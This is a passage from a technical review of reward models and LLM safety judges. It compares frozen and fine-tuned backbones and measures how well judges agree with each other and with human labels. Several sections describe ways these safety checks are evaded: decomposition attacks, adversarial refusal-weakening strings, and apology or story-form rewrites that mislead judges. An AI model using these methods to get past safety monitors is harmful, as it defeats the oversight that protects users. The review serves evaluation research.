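The frozen model hardly improves. Fifty times as much data raised its accuracy on Unified-Feedback by 1.6 points, while the fine-tuned model gained 6. The head seems to have extracted nearly everything it could from the embeddings by 8,000 pairs, and only changing the embeddings themselves could add more. The head in *OR Else* points the same way. It saw its 8,000 training pairs three times, yet still got almost 40% of them wrong. A head that was overfitting would have done much better on its own training data. (The backbone there was small and compressed to four bits per weight, which can't have helped.)

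With 8,000 pairs, the frozen model beats the fine-tuned one only on HHH Alignment, by 3.7 points. The two tie on MT-Bench, and the frozen model is already 3.9 points behind on Unified-Feedback. The frozen model's score on HHH Alignment also fell by 2.4 points as its training data grew, for no obvious reason, so gaps of this size may be partly noise.

Yang and colleagues explain the reversal by feature distortion, an effect earlier researchers had found in image classifiers. Fine-tuning usually starts with a head whose weights are random. Suppose the head is linear, so that a response's score is *w*·*h*, where *h* is the embedding and *w* the head's weights. The Bradley–Terry loss then pushes the embedding of each preferred response in the direction of *w*, and that of each rejected response the opposite way. Because *w* is random at first, the early updates shift the embeddings along an arbitrary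 direction. The head and the embeddings then adapt to each other on the training texts. The embeddings of unfamiliar texts may not shift in the same way, and the head can score those texts less accurately than if the backbone had been left unchanged.

The damage from fine-tuning matters less with 400,000 pairs, because the training texts are more varied and the extra trainable weights have enough data to learn something useful. A frozen backbone avoids this damage, but it can't learn anything new about preferences.

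If this explanation is right, protecting the embeddings during fine-tuning should combine the advantages of both methods, and the "text-generation loss" rows suggest that it does. Yang and colleagues kept the model's original output layer next to the new head, and trained the backbone to keep predicting the text of preferred responses while it learned to score responses. With 8,000 pairs, this beat both alternatives on all three tests. The result doesn't prove that distortion was the problem, because an extra loss of this kind also reduces ordinary overfitting. But a developer who has a graphics card and cares only about accuracy should probably fine-tune this way, even with little data. Training the two-billion-parameter model on 40,000 pairs took Yang and colleagues about 30 hours on one card.

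These results don't contradict Sun and colleagues, who agree that fine-tuning can do better when labels are plentiful and clean. They also acknowledge that cheaper computing may eventually make the embedding-based approach obsolete.

### Human labels and larger backbones

Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, measured how well a frozen language model's hidden states predict the human choices in Anthropic's data. The model was Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, which runs its layers four times for every token. After training on 32,000 pairs, a linear probe picked the preferred reply in 61.5% of 8,000 new pairs, and a small nonlinear network that scored each reply separately picked it in 64.9%. Always choosing the longer reply would have been right 51.8% of the time.

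Annotator errors limit how high these figures can be. If annotators err on about 25% of pairs, a model that always picked the better reply would match their choices only 75% of the time. By that rough standard, the nonlinear network got about 60% of the way from chance to the maximum. It also beat a linear probe on the same inputs by 2.3 points, so some of the preference information does not lie along a single direction. The figures pool helpful and harmless pairs, and we can't tell from them what fine-tuning Ouro would have added.

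An earlier version of Kirin's paper reported 95.2% accuracy for a model that read both replies together and 84.5% for a linear probe. Kirin has withdrawn both results. The first model had learned to favour whichever reply came first, and the test always put the preferred reply first. When Kirin swapped the order, accuracy fell from 94.9% to 19.2%. The probe's test examples came from the same pairs as its training examples. A reward model that scores each response separately can't learn to favour the first reply, but its training and test examples can easily come from the same pairs. Any result far above 75% on Anthropic's human labels is a reason to check how the researchers split the data.

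Backbones have also grown since these two-billion-parameter experiments, and it isn't clear which method this favours. A larger model gives a head richer embeddings to use, but it may also gain more from fine-tuning. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) compares the two methods on tasks that combine images and text, using backbones from 2 to 32 billion parameters. Full fine-tuning matched a trained head on one benchmark only at 8 billion parameters and above, and on another it still trailed at 32 billion. That last run stopped at step 150 of a planned 400, so it may understate what fine-tuning can do. It is also unclear how far the result carries over to chatbot text.

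In the same work, one head on a two-billion-parameter backbone learned the wrong distinction, between human-written and model-written captions. On a benchmark where models wrote both responses, it tended to score the worse one higher.

### Freezing a backbone that already knows preferences

A developer can also fine-tune the whole model first and freeze the backbone afterwards. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) argues for updating only the head of an existing reward model while the chatbot is being trained. The backbone has already learned general representations from a large amount of text, while the head depends entirely on preference data. Earlier research also found that retraining only the last layer on a small dataset can make a network more robust.

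ArmoRM, a 2024 reward model by Wang and colleagues that predicts 19 ratings, is a more elaborate version of this. Its frozen backbone is a Llama-3 8B reward model that other researchers had already fine-tuned on preferences. Wang and colleagues trained the linear layer on ratings from eight datasets, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Most responses have only a few of the 19 ratings, and the loss ignores the missing ones. They then subtract a multiple of the verbosity rating from each of the other ratings, choosing the multiple so that the adjusted rating no longer correlates with verbosity on a reference dataset. The gating network, trained on about a million preference pairs, sets the weight of each rating for a given prompt. The weights are never negative and sum to 1, and a response's score is the weighted sum of its adjusted ratings.

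Suppose there are only two ratings, helpfulness and safety. One response gets 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, and a more cautious one gets 0.3 and 0.95. For a prompt about explosives, the gate might put a weight of 0.7 on safety and 0.3 on helpfulness, which gives the cautious response a total of 0.755 and the other 0.34. For a prompt about cooking, with a weight of only 0.05 on safety, the cautious response gets 0.33 and the other 0.86. This is sensible for most prompts, but the gate sets the weights without using the response. If an innocent-looking prompt gets a dangerous answer, even a correct safety rating may barely affect the total.

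Wang and colleagues tested ArmoRM on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in several categories. The overall score below also includes another category at half weight.

| Evaluator | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 89.0 |
| The reward model that supplied its backbone | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 83.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo as a judge | 95.3 | 74.3 | 87.2 | 86.9 | 84.2 |

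ArmoRM and the older reward model share the same backbone weights, so the 5.4-point gain comes entirely from what Wang and colleagues trained on top. They attribute the gain to the design, but the new data may have contributed as much, since the linear layer and the gate learned from hundreds of thousands of extra ratings and pairs. These included 80,000 pairs from a dataset of graded steps in maths solutions, and Reasoning is one of the two categories that improved most. Retraining an ordinary single-score head on the same pairs would help separate the effect of the data from that of the design, but the paper doesn't report this. It also doesn't include a comparison with a general Llama-3 backbone, so it shows how good a frozen reward model's embeddings are, but not an ordinary chatbot's.

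Yang and colleagues also used RewardBench, but left their frozen model out of those tables. After training on 400,000 pairs, their fine-tuned Gemma 2B scored 73.8% on Safety but only 38.0% on Chat Hard, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Chat Hard contains pairs in which the worse answer is superficially attractive.

*reward-lens* (2026) hints at what fine-tuning changes by tracking the gap between the preferred and rejected responses through a reward model's layers and recording where it first reaches half its final size. In Skywork-Reward, a fine-tuned model with a single score, the gap reached that point about 90% of the way through, whatever quality the pairs tested. In ArmoRM, it did so earlier on average, and the point varied widely between pairs. *reward-lens* attributes this to ArmoRM's many ratings and its gate, though the two models also differ in their training data. Still,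 the late result for Skywork-Reward suggests that fine-tuning for a single score has much of its effect in the last few layers. In frozen general models, by contrast, harm was easiest to detect in the middle layers.

### Do ArmoRM's labels mean what they say?

ArmoRM's separate ratings are supposed to let a developer see why a response scored well, and notice if the reason was length rather than helpfulness. This works only if each rating measures the attribute it is named after.

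The model card, *ArmoRM Llama3 8B v0.1*, lists all 19 scores, each named after a dataset and one of its ratings. Only one, "beavertails-is_safe", is about safety, and it comes from yes-or-no labels on 30,000 examples. Two are called helpfulness, but one predicts the ratings of about 200 American annotators and the other predicts GPT-4's, which were given under different instructions. Five concern computer code, including "readability", which was never meant for prose. Anyone who shortens the names to general words such as "readability" or "complexity" is likely to misread the scores.

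The ratings also overlap. Wang and colleagues found that most of them correlated strongly with verbosity, so they added the correction. It removes the correlation with verbosity on average on one dataset, but some of that correlation may return on other kinds of text.

RewardBench can't show whether the ratings are labelled correctly, because the published scores are for the weighted sum. A bad rating has little effect on that sum if the gate gives it little weight. Testing the ratings one at a time on ordinary preference pairs can't show this either. The more helpful of two responses is often also clearer, longer and more accurate, so a rating can predict people's choices without measuring the quality it is named after. And a good safety rating will look useless on pairs where both responses are safe.

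A fair test needs pairs of responses that differ a lot in one quality and hardly at all in the others. Developers can assemble such pairs from datasets in which annotators rate each response on several qualities. If the safety rating predicted which response was more helpful in pairs matched for safety, developers would know that it doesn't measure only safety.

### What reward models' embeddings record

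Huo, Wang and colleagues took a different route to the same question. In *Probing Preference Representations* (2025), they ignored the reward models' scores and trained linear probes on their frozen embeddings. Their benchmark, MRMBench, covers harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, with roughly 10,000 to 15,000 training examples and about 1,000 test examples for each. The easy version has two labels per quality, such as harmful and harmless, and the hard version has three. These are some of the results on the easy version:

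| Embeddings from | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B (reward model) | 90.9% | 71.1% |
| QRM-LLaMA-3.1-8B-v2 (reward model) | 86.5% | 69.8% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct (baseline) | 80.4% | 66.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B (baseline) | 68.7% | 60.1% |
| RM-Gemma-2B (reward model) | 54.5% | 71.7% |

Nearly every model scores higher on harmlessness than on helpfulness, by 14 points for the Llama baseline. The two columns come from different datasets with different shares of each label, so this gap doesn't necessarily show that harmlessness is easier to predict. The helpfulness scores may also be largely uninformative.

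The last row, RM-Gemma-2B, shows why. It scored 54.5% on harmlessness with two labels and 45.5% with three. These figures add up to 100%, as they would if the probe called every response harmful in the two-label version and every response harmless in the three-label version. On helpfulness it scored 71.7% in both versions, as it would if it called every response helpful and 71.7% of them were. Huo and colleagues merged labels to get a split of about 42% to 58%, but the test set may be less balanced. If this reading is right, a probe that always answered "helpful" would beat the Llama baseline and all but one of the other models in the main results.

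MRMBench gives good evidence that embeddings contain information about harmlessness, since accuracies of 80.4% and 90.9% are far above the 54.5% from always giving the same answer. It gives very little evidence about whether they contain information about helpfulness. Precision and recall for each label would have been more informative than accuracy.

The benchmark may also conflict with Sun and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning added nothing on Harmless. GPM's embeddings beat the Llama baseline's by 10.5 points on harmlessness and 4.8 on helpfulness. If the baseline is an ordinary chat model, then training on preferences greatly improved how well the embeddings capture harmlessness. But Huo and colleagues say in one place that their baselines were also trained on preference data, so it is unclear what the 10.5 points measure. Predicting harmlessness labels for a varied set of responses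 may also be harder than picking the less harmful of two.

Huo and colleagues argue that the probes' accuracy predicts how useful a reward model will be. They trained ten reward models on between 50,000 and 400,000 pairs, used each to train a chatbot, and compared the resulting chatbots with the original. For every quality, the correlation between probe accuracy and the chatbot's win rate was above 0.8. But more training data would probably raise both accuracy and win rate, so the correlation doesn't show that probe accuracy can predict which of two reward models trained on the same amount of data will be more useful.

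### Why helpfulness may be harder

People easily confuse the claim that helpfulness is harder for any reward model to judge with the claim that freezing the backbone harms helpfulness ratings more than harmlessness ratings.

There is some evidence that safety is easier to judge than chat quality. Chat Hard was the weakest of the four main categories for the fine-tuned models above and for GPT-4 Turbo, and Pan found that small encoders did well on safety and reasoning but poorly on conversation. But safety isn't always easier. ArmoRM's parent model scored 99.4% on ordinary Chat pairs and 87.8% on Safety. The difficulty seems to depend on how subtle the difference between the responses is.

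The direct evidence for the second claim comes from Sun and colleagues, who found that heads matched fine-tuned Gemma 2B on Harmless but did worse on Helpful. Disagreement among human annotators, though probably greater for helpfulness, can't explain this result, because the annotators were simulated and the researchers set their error rates. Fine-tuned Gemma 2B did better with the same text, so a model of that size could get the information about helpfulness from it. Either the final embedding had lost some of that information or the head couldn't use it, and the experiment doesn't show which.

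The rest is conjecture, including the most popular explanation, which is that harmful responses often differ from harmless ones in their subject or in whether the chatbot refused. A language model has to represent both to predict the next word, so the embedding is likely to record them prominently. Helpfulness depends more on whether the response answers the particular question correctly and in the right amount of detail, and an error that ruins an otherwise excellent answer, such as a wrong dosage, can barely change the embedding.

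This is plausible, but frozen hidden states do contain some information about correctness. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, linear classifiers distinguished right from wrong maths solutions about 80% of the time. The embedding may record most of what makes a response helpful, and the difficulty may lie in weighing that information. For example, a short answer is good when the question is about a train time but bad when it calls for a legal explanation. A linear head has to give brevity the same weight in both cases, unless the embedding already combines it with the type of question. ArmoRM's gate is designed to vary the weights, and Kirin's nonlinear network beat the linear probe, but neither result separates helpfulness from harmlessness.

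Two experiments would help distinguish these explanations. One would compare safe and dangerous answers on the same subject, with no refusals, to test whether heads still match fine-tuned models on harmlessness when topic doesn't separate the answers. The other would give a larger head the vectors of every token instead of only the last. If the gap on Helpful closed, the last token's vector was losing information. If the gap remained, the backbone probably didn't compute how helpful the response was and would need fine-tuning to do so.

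## How far do LLM safety judges agree with one another?

Developers often test a small reward model or classifier by checking how closely it agrees with an LLM judge. The result depends heavily on which judge they pick. LLM judges mostly agree about refusals and overt violence, but on a broad mix of responses their agreement can be close to chance. Human labels make a better reference. Some judges match human labels about as well as a second person would, while others do little better than guessing on responses to adversarial prompts.

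### A panel of seven judges

To label training data for their small encoders, Jeon and colleagues ran seven judges on 563,216 prompt–response pairs. The pairs came from sending 9,968 prompts from 14 datasets to 16 chatbots, using several kinds of attack. Five judges were general models following written instructions, four sets of which came from published safety benchmarks. The other two were versions of Llama Guard, Meta's guard model. The last column below shows how often each judge flagged the held-out test responses.

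| Judge | Underlying model | Responses flagged as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.1% |
| Claude judge | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Llama Guard 3 | 9.1% |
| SorryBench | GPT-4o-mini | 7.3% |
| AILuminate | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.1% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Llama Guard 4 | 3.5% |
| JailbreakBench | Llama 3.3 70B | 3.1% |

Fleiss' kappa for the whole panel was 0.232 on the 563,216 training pairs, but agreement varied widely between pairs of judges. Cohen's kappa was 0.668 between SorryBench and AILuminate, but only 0.115 between StrongREJECT and Llama Guard 3, and 0.033 between StrongREJECT and the Claude judge. StrongREJECT and the Claude judge both run on Claude Haiku 4.5, while SorryBench and AILuminate run on models from different companies. So in this panel, the judges' instructions seem to affect agreement more than their underlying models do.

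Agreement was especially low on decomposition attacks, with a kappa of 0.095. The attacker splits a harmful request into four questions that each look harmless, has the chatbot answer them separately, and then asks it to combine the answers. The final request can look harmless by itself, so a judge that bases its verdict mostly on the request may disagree with one that bases it mostly on the combined answer.

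### Thresholds, definitions and wording

Two judges can have a very low kappa just because one is stricter than the other. On the held-out responses, StrongREJECT flagged 25.1% and JailbreakBench flagged 3.1%. Suppose the stricter judge flags everything the other does. The two then agree on 78% of responses, but judges flagging at random at those rates would agree on 73.4%, so kappa is only 0.17. A developer could fix this kind of disagreement by moving a threshold if one of the judges gives a graded score.

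StrongREJECT and the Claude judge flagged the same share of the held-out responses, so a difference in strictness probably doesn't explain their kappa of 0.033. If their rates were also similar on the training data, they must have flagged largely different responses. Jeon and colleagues describe StrongREJECT as compliance-oriented, meaning it rates how fully a response does what the user asked. Some of their datasets contain harmless prompts that test whether chatbots refuse too much. StrongREJECT may therefore have flagged many full answers to these prompts that the Claude judge rightly passed.

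Benchmarks also treat particular features of a response differently. According to *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), StrongREJECT instructs its judge to ignore disclaimers and warnings, while JailbreakBench instructs its judge to treat an empty promise to help as harmless. But judges don't always follow their instructions. In the same paper, the JailbreakBench judge gave these empty promises an average harmfulness score of 0.961 out of 1.

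Guard models also differ in the kinds of harm they flag. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) compares three of them on responses from chatbots that look up documents before answering. Llama Guard and WildGuard agreed with a kappa of 0.66, but their kappas with ShieldGemma were only 0.47 and 0.48. ShieldGemma flagged far fewer responses about cyberattacks and financial crime than the other two, but more about explosives and chemical weapons.

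Some disagreement may arise because judges confuse the harmfulness of the prompt with that of the response. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) compares existing labels for prompts with an LLM judge's labels for the responses to them. The two sets had a kappa of only 0.27, mainly because chatbots often respond safely to malicious prompts. A judge swayed by the prompt will therefore often disagree with one that rates only the response.

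LLM judges can disagree even when they are given the same instructions. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* had six general-purpose models answer the same questions about responses written by GPT-4o-mini, and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa. For English responses to queries about violence, crime and similar subjects, alpha was 0.90 on whether the chatbot had refused and 0.60 on whether the response was safe. For queries that sought advice in regulated fields such as finance, or asked the chatbot to make decisions about people, alpha on safety was −0.04, slightly worse than chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of these responses unsafe on the grounds that a chatbot shouldn't give such advice at all, while the other judges rated far more of them safe.

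Judges seem to apply their own idea of safety. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges, mostly on user prompts. Removing the definition of safety hardly changed the judges' accuracy. When the researchers changed the definition so that more than 15% of verdicts should have flipped, only about 5% did. More than twice as many verdicts flipped when the researchers kept the new rules but asked for "1" or "2" without mentioning safety. This may help explain how StrongREJECT and the Claude judge could differ so much despite running on the same model, since a question about compliance leaves less room for the model's own idea of safety.

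Even small changes in the wording of a judge's instructions can change its ratings. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 twelve versions of a judge's instructions, all with the same definition of harm. Each version rated six chatbots' responses to the 400 requests in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses rated harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the version. Agreement between versions averaged a kappa of 0.62, which fell to 0.47 when Zhang spread the versions across three judge models.

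Most of this instability came from copyright requests. Averaged over the six chatbots, the harmful rate varied by about 12 points between versions. Copyright requests make up a quarter of HarmBench, and their harmful rate varied by 39.6 points, which accounts for roughly 10 of the 12. The rate varied by only 4.3 points for chemical and biological requests and 3.5 for cybercrime. So a judge's wording matters much more when people would also disagree about whether a response is harmful, as with a close paraphrase of a copyrighted text, than when the harm is clearer.

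### What filtering does to agreement

Jeon and colleagues filtered their data to reduce the disagreement. They labeled a response safe if none of the seven judges flagged it and harmful if at least five did, and they discarded responses with one to four flags. This removed about 45% of the pairs, leaving about 307,000, and raised Fleiss' kappa to about 0.805.

Much of that increase comes from the filtering rule itself. If seven judges each flagged 20% of the responses at random, without reading them, their kappa would be zero. The filter would keep about 21% of the responses, nearly all flagged by no judge and a few flagged by five or more. On those responses, the judges' kappa would be 0.68. The unfiltered kappa of 0.232 is therefore the one that measures how well the judges agree.

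The rule also requires more agreement to keep a safe response than a harmful one. It discards a response that six judges call safe and one calls harmful, but keeps one that five call harmful and two call safe. Two of the judges flag far more responses than the rest, so many of the discarded responses probably had only one or two harmful votes, from those two judges. Many of these would be borderline cases, which a deployed safety filter still has to decide.

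Discarding disputed examples is a sensible way to get cleaner training labels, but doing the same to test data inflates the judges' scores. Jeon and colleagues also report results on a filtered version of their held-out data, in which a response counts as safe only if no judge flagged it. No judge on the panel can therefore raise a false alarm, so all seven have a precision of 100%, which the researchers acknowledge is inevitable. On the unfiltered held-out data, the Claude judge's precision was 19%.

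### Judges against human labels

Several recent checks of LLM judges against human labels are encouraging. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), two people labelled 185 responses to harmful requests and agreed almost perfectly on which were unsafe, with a kappa of 0.963. Two LLM judges matched the final human labels with kappas of 0.780 and 0.755. Both judges were a little too strict. One wrongly flagged six safe responses and the other seven, while each missed only one unsafe response.

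Human annotators don't always agree well with each other. The two in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* had a kappa of 0.664. One flagged 161 responses, the other 103, and the LLM judge 163. The judge's labels matched the first annotator's more closely than the second annotator's did. *Chain of Risk* (2026) reports a similar result for chatbots' written reasoning. On a five-point severity scale, an LLM judge and a person gave the same score 84.7% of the time, and two people did so 80.9% of the time, though the check covered only 80 samples.

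Choosing the safer of two responses seems harder. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 LLM judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, on 2,303 pairs of responses, each labeled by three people. The judges agreed with the majority human choice only 62% to 71% of the time. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

The same researchers found that some judges relied on superficial cues. They added an apology and a statement of refusal to the start of a response and asked the judges to compare it with the original. The rest of the response, including the harmful content, was unchanged, so the correct answer was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo nearly always rated the apologetic version as safer, while Cohere's Command R Plus usually recognised the tie. A judge like GPT-4 Turbo could agree well with human labels simply because most safe responses in the test begin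 with an apology.

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of style by having a language model rewrite 100 chatbot responses, half of them harmful, as stories. A human annotator labelled the stories without seeing the original labels and agreed with all of them, so the rewriting hadn't changed which responses were harmful. But HarmBench's classifier, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model, missed 36% of the harmful responses in story form, up from 12% in the original form. WildGuard missed 12%, up from 2%, while Llama Guard 3 missed 2%, down from 4%. With only 50 harmful responses, Llama Guard 3's change amounts to a single response, but HarmBench's classifier missed 12 more.

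### Near chance on adversarial responses

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) reports the most pessimistic result. The researchers attacked four open models, from Gemma 3 1B to Qwen3 32B, using 100 HarmBench requests and five methods, which ranged from asking directly to adding strings of characters that a computer search had found to weaken refusals. People then rated 6,642 of the responses from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted 3 or above as harmful. A response could count as harmful even if its instructions wouldn't have worked.

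The researchers compared these ratings with the verdicts of four fine-tuned judges: Aegis-Guard, HarmBench's classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. On a balanced set of 2,746 responses, the judges' accuracy was often close to the 50% expected from guessing. HarmBench's classifier got 45% on Llama 3.1 8B's responses to direct requests and 58% on Gemma 3 27B's. In *Know Thy Judge*, the same classifier had scored 83% on the original responses and Llama Guard 3 had scored 92%.

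Changing the judges' thresholds wouldn't have helped much. JailJudge's AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B's responses ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, so it could barely rank harmful responses above harmless ones.

How the researchers chose the responses explains part of this. To save on labelling, they showed people only the responses that a StrongREJECT judge had already rated as harmful. This removed most of the plain refusals, which judges find easy. It left responses that had already convinced one automated judge, and a similar judge is likely to make the same mistakes on them. By the paper's counts, people found 1,437 of the responses harmful and 5,205 harmless, so about 78% of StrongREJECT's flags were wrong. (The paper attaches the percentages to the opposite groups, apparently by mistake, since it also says that the lowest ratings were the most common.)

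The near-chance accuracy therefore applies to suspicious-looking responses from attacked models. It doesn't measure how well these judges do on everyday conversations, and the researchers didn't test a current general model as a judge. But a developer who measures how often attacks succeed must rely on verdicts about these suspicious-looking responses. In one of the paper's comparisons, the attack with the highest success rate according to the judge had the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

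Agreement among the judges didn't reliably mean they were right. On some requests, the four judges were nearly unanimous and usually wrong. When three judges all misjudged a response, the fourth judge's accuracy fell as low as 17%, much worse than guessing. Jeon and colleagues rely on a majority vote to average out individual judges' biases, but voting can't remove errors that most of the judges share.

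### How wrong labels limit a classifier's score

Wrong safety labels limit a classifier's measured accuracy, just as annotators' errors do with preference data. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a perfect classifier scores 90%. A classifier that is right 90% of the time, with errors independent of those in the labels, scores 82%, because it matches a label when both are right (0.9 × 0.9 = 81%) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1 = 1%). The label errors lower both scores and shrink the difference between the classifiers from 10 points to 8.

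Label errors lower F1 much more when harm is rare. If 50 of 1,000 responses are harmful, and the labels are wrong for 10% of the harmful responses and 10% of the safe ones, 140 responses will be labeled harmful, only 45 of them correctly. A perfect classifier would flag the 50 harmful responses, 45 of which are labeled harmful. Its measured precision would be 90%, but its recall would be 32% (45 of 140) and its F1 would be 0.47. A low F1 on such data may therefore reflect errors in the labels more than errors by the classifier.

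Careful relabelling can help, though people also find borderline cases difficult. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), people relabelled user prompts that a strong guard model had got wrong, and they agreed with each other only moderately (kappa 0.55). Replacing the original labels with theirs still raised the average F1 of classifiers on held-out data from 0.800 to 0.811.

The ceiling no longer applies if the classifier makes the same errors as the labels, which is likely when the same judges labeled both the training and test data. If 10% of the test labels are wrong, a classifier that copies every label would score 100% despite being right 90% of the time, while one that is right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would score 86%. A developer who trusted that test would choose the worse classifier. To detect this, the developer needs some labels that come from neither the training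 judges nor models that tend to make the same mistakes. In practice, these usually come from people.

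## Does a classifier on frozen embeddings match LLM-based safety judges?

A classifier on frozen embeddings often matches or beats guard models, especially when its training labels come from the same source as the test. On text from new sources, it seems to do slightly worse than a large general model prompted as a judge. Nearly all of this evidence comes from classifiers trained on safe/unsafe labels. No published study appears to have compared an embedding-based reward model trained on preferences with LLM safety judges on the same human-labelled responses.

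### How close the direct evidence comes

The best evidence for a match is ArmoRM, which scored 92.2% on RewardBench's safety pairs, compared with 87.2% for GPT-4 Turbo and 86.7% for GPT-4o as judges. Wang and colleagues concluded that it could replace GPT-4 cheaply in many annotation jobs. But its backbone was already a fine-tuned reward model, which had matched the GPT-4 judges with its original head, so the result is weak evidence of how a head on an ordinary chatbot's embeddings would perform.

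The size of ArmoRM's lead is also uncertain. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reports 88.1% for GPT-4o on the same category, and *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) reports 85.7%, presumably because the model version, the instructions or the exact set of pairs differed. Reward models can also score higher because their training data included the benchmark's prompts. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), the second release of Skywork-Reward left out 4,957 training pairs that overlapped with RewardBench prompts. ArmoRM was also trained on large public preference datasets, so its training data could have contained similar overlaps.

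*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* includes a comparison on general backbones, with at most 130 labelled examples for training. One of the methods, sparse attention vectors (SAV), classifies responses from the activations of a few attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. The paper's own method is closer to a judge. It averages attention-head activations over the examples, inserts the averages into the model while it reads a new response, and uses the probability that the model answers "Yes" as the score. These are the accuracies on RewardBench's safety pairs:

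| Method | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same model as a judge, no examples | 68.9% | 75.9% |
| Same model as a judge, eight examples | 58.7% | 80.0% |
| SAV | 69.4% | 76.5% |
| Inserted activations | 71.0% | 78.0% |

Judging from the percentages, the test set had about 610 pairs. Each percentage therefore has a standard error of nearly 2 points, and SAV's lead over the judge without examples could easily be due to chance. A classifier on frozen activations did about as well as the same model asked directly, and both did much worse than GPT-4o. The classifier might well have done better with thousands of training pairs instead of 130.

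The evidence is better for fine-tuned reward models. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested over 100 of them, along with LLM judges, on a harder benchmark. Its safety section has 450 prompts, each with one right response and three wrong ones, so random guessing would score 25%. GPT-4o graded the responses using written rubrics, and the researchers checked every example by hand. Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model with eight billion parameters, scored 96.7%, compared with 90.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 89.5% for Claude Opus 4 and 88.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

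So a single score from a fairly small model can beat large judges of that generation, at least in this format. But the right response in each example is the one that doesn't comply with the request, which helps any reward model that favours refusals. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flagged six of the safety examples as doubtful, including one where the "right" response refuses to write a *Game of Thrones* script. Six examples are too few to explain the gap, but a general preference for refusals could explain some of it.

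Malik and colleagues also found that the same eight-billion-parameter model scored 81.1% on safety after training on one preference dataset and 88.0% after training on another. The accuracy of a head on frozen embeddings presumably also depends on its training data, so one failed attempt to match a judge would be weak evidence that no such head could.

*Graph-Based Testing of Conditional Mean Independence* (2026) gives weaker evidence, because it tests only whether embeddings are related to ratings. It finds that they are, both for human quality ratings and for the preferences of a small LLM judge, Mistral-7B. The Mistral test used 3,000 pairs of responses and adjusted for length and for which chatbot wrote each response. A head would therefore have something to learn from, but the relationship could still be too weak for accurate predictions.

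### SIREN and its matched guard models

Jiao and colleagues trained their probe, SIREN, on selected neurons from every layer of frozen general models. They compared it with guard models made by fine-tuning all the weights of those same models for safety. The scores below are F1 averaged over the harmful and safe classes.

| Benchmark | Labels are for | SIREN on Qwen3-4B | Qwen3Guard-4B | SIREN on Llama-3.1-8B | Llama Guard 3 8B |
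|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | Prompts | 83.5 | 84.9 | 83.1 | 72.2 |
| OpenAI Moderation | User text | 91.2 | 78.3 | 92.0 | 85.3 |
| Aegis | Prompts and responses | 82.9 | 78.2 | 82.9 | 67.1 |
| Aegis 2.0 | Prompts and responses | 83.4 | 82.5 | 82.9 | 78.0 |
| WildGuard | Prompts and responses | 88.3 | 90.6 | 86.7 | 81.3 |
| SafeRLHF | Responses | 93.2 | 89.2 | 92.5 | 86.2 |
| BeaverTails | Responses | 84.3 | 80.1 | 83.8 | 68.8 |
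| Average | | 86.7 | 83.4 | 86.3 | 77.0 |

SIREN also had the higher average on the two smaller backbones, scoring 85.6 against Qwen3Guard-0.6B's 81.7 and 85.7 against Llama Guard 3 1B's 70.7. It scored higher than both sizes of Llama Guard on every benchmark, but lower than both sizes of Qwen3Guard on ToxicChat and WildGuard.

SIREN's lead over Qwen3Guard-4B averages 3.3 points, but more than half of that comes from OpenAI Moderation. On the other six benchmarks, the average lead is 1.7 points. SIREN leads by 4.0 and 4.2 points on the two response benchmarks, which are the most relevant to rating chatbots. For WildGuard and the Aegis datasets, the published scores don't separate prompts from responses, so SIREN could be better at one and worse at the other.

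A linear probe on the best single layer of Qwen3-4B averaged about 79, nearly 8 points below SIREN and about 4 below Qwen3Guard-4B, even though it trained on the same labels as SIREN. SIREN's gain over the linear probe came from combining layers and using a nonlinear network with 14 million parameters. That is far fewer parameters than a guard model has, but far more than the few thousand people usually associate with probes.

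### The advantage of training on a benchmark's own data

SIREN was trained on 236,528 texts from these same seven datasets, excluding the test examples, so it learned how each dataset's annotators used the word "harmful". Annotators for one dataset may label crude insults as harmful while those for another do not. A guard model follows its maker's policy and loses points wherever a benchmark's policy differs, even if its labels are sensible.

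OpenAI Moderation seems to be an extreme case. The public dataset has 1,680 texts and no separate training split. Jiao and colleagues list 1,344 training examples from it, exactly 80%, so they probably tested on the remaining 20%. The training and test texts would then come from the same annotators and the same source. SIREN's lead over Qwen3Guard is largest on this benchmark.

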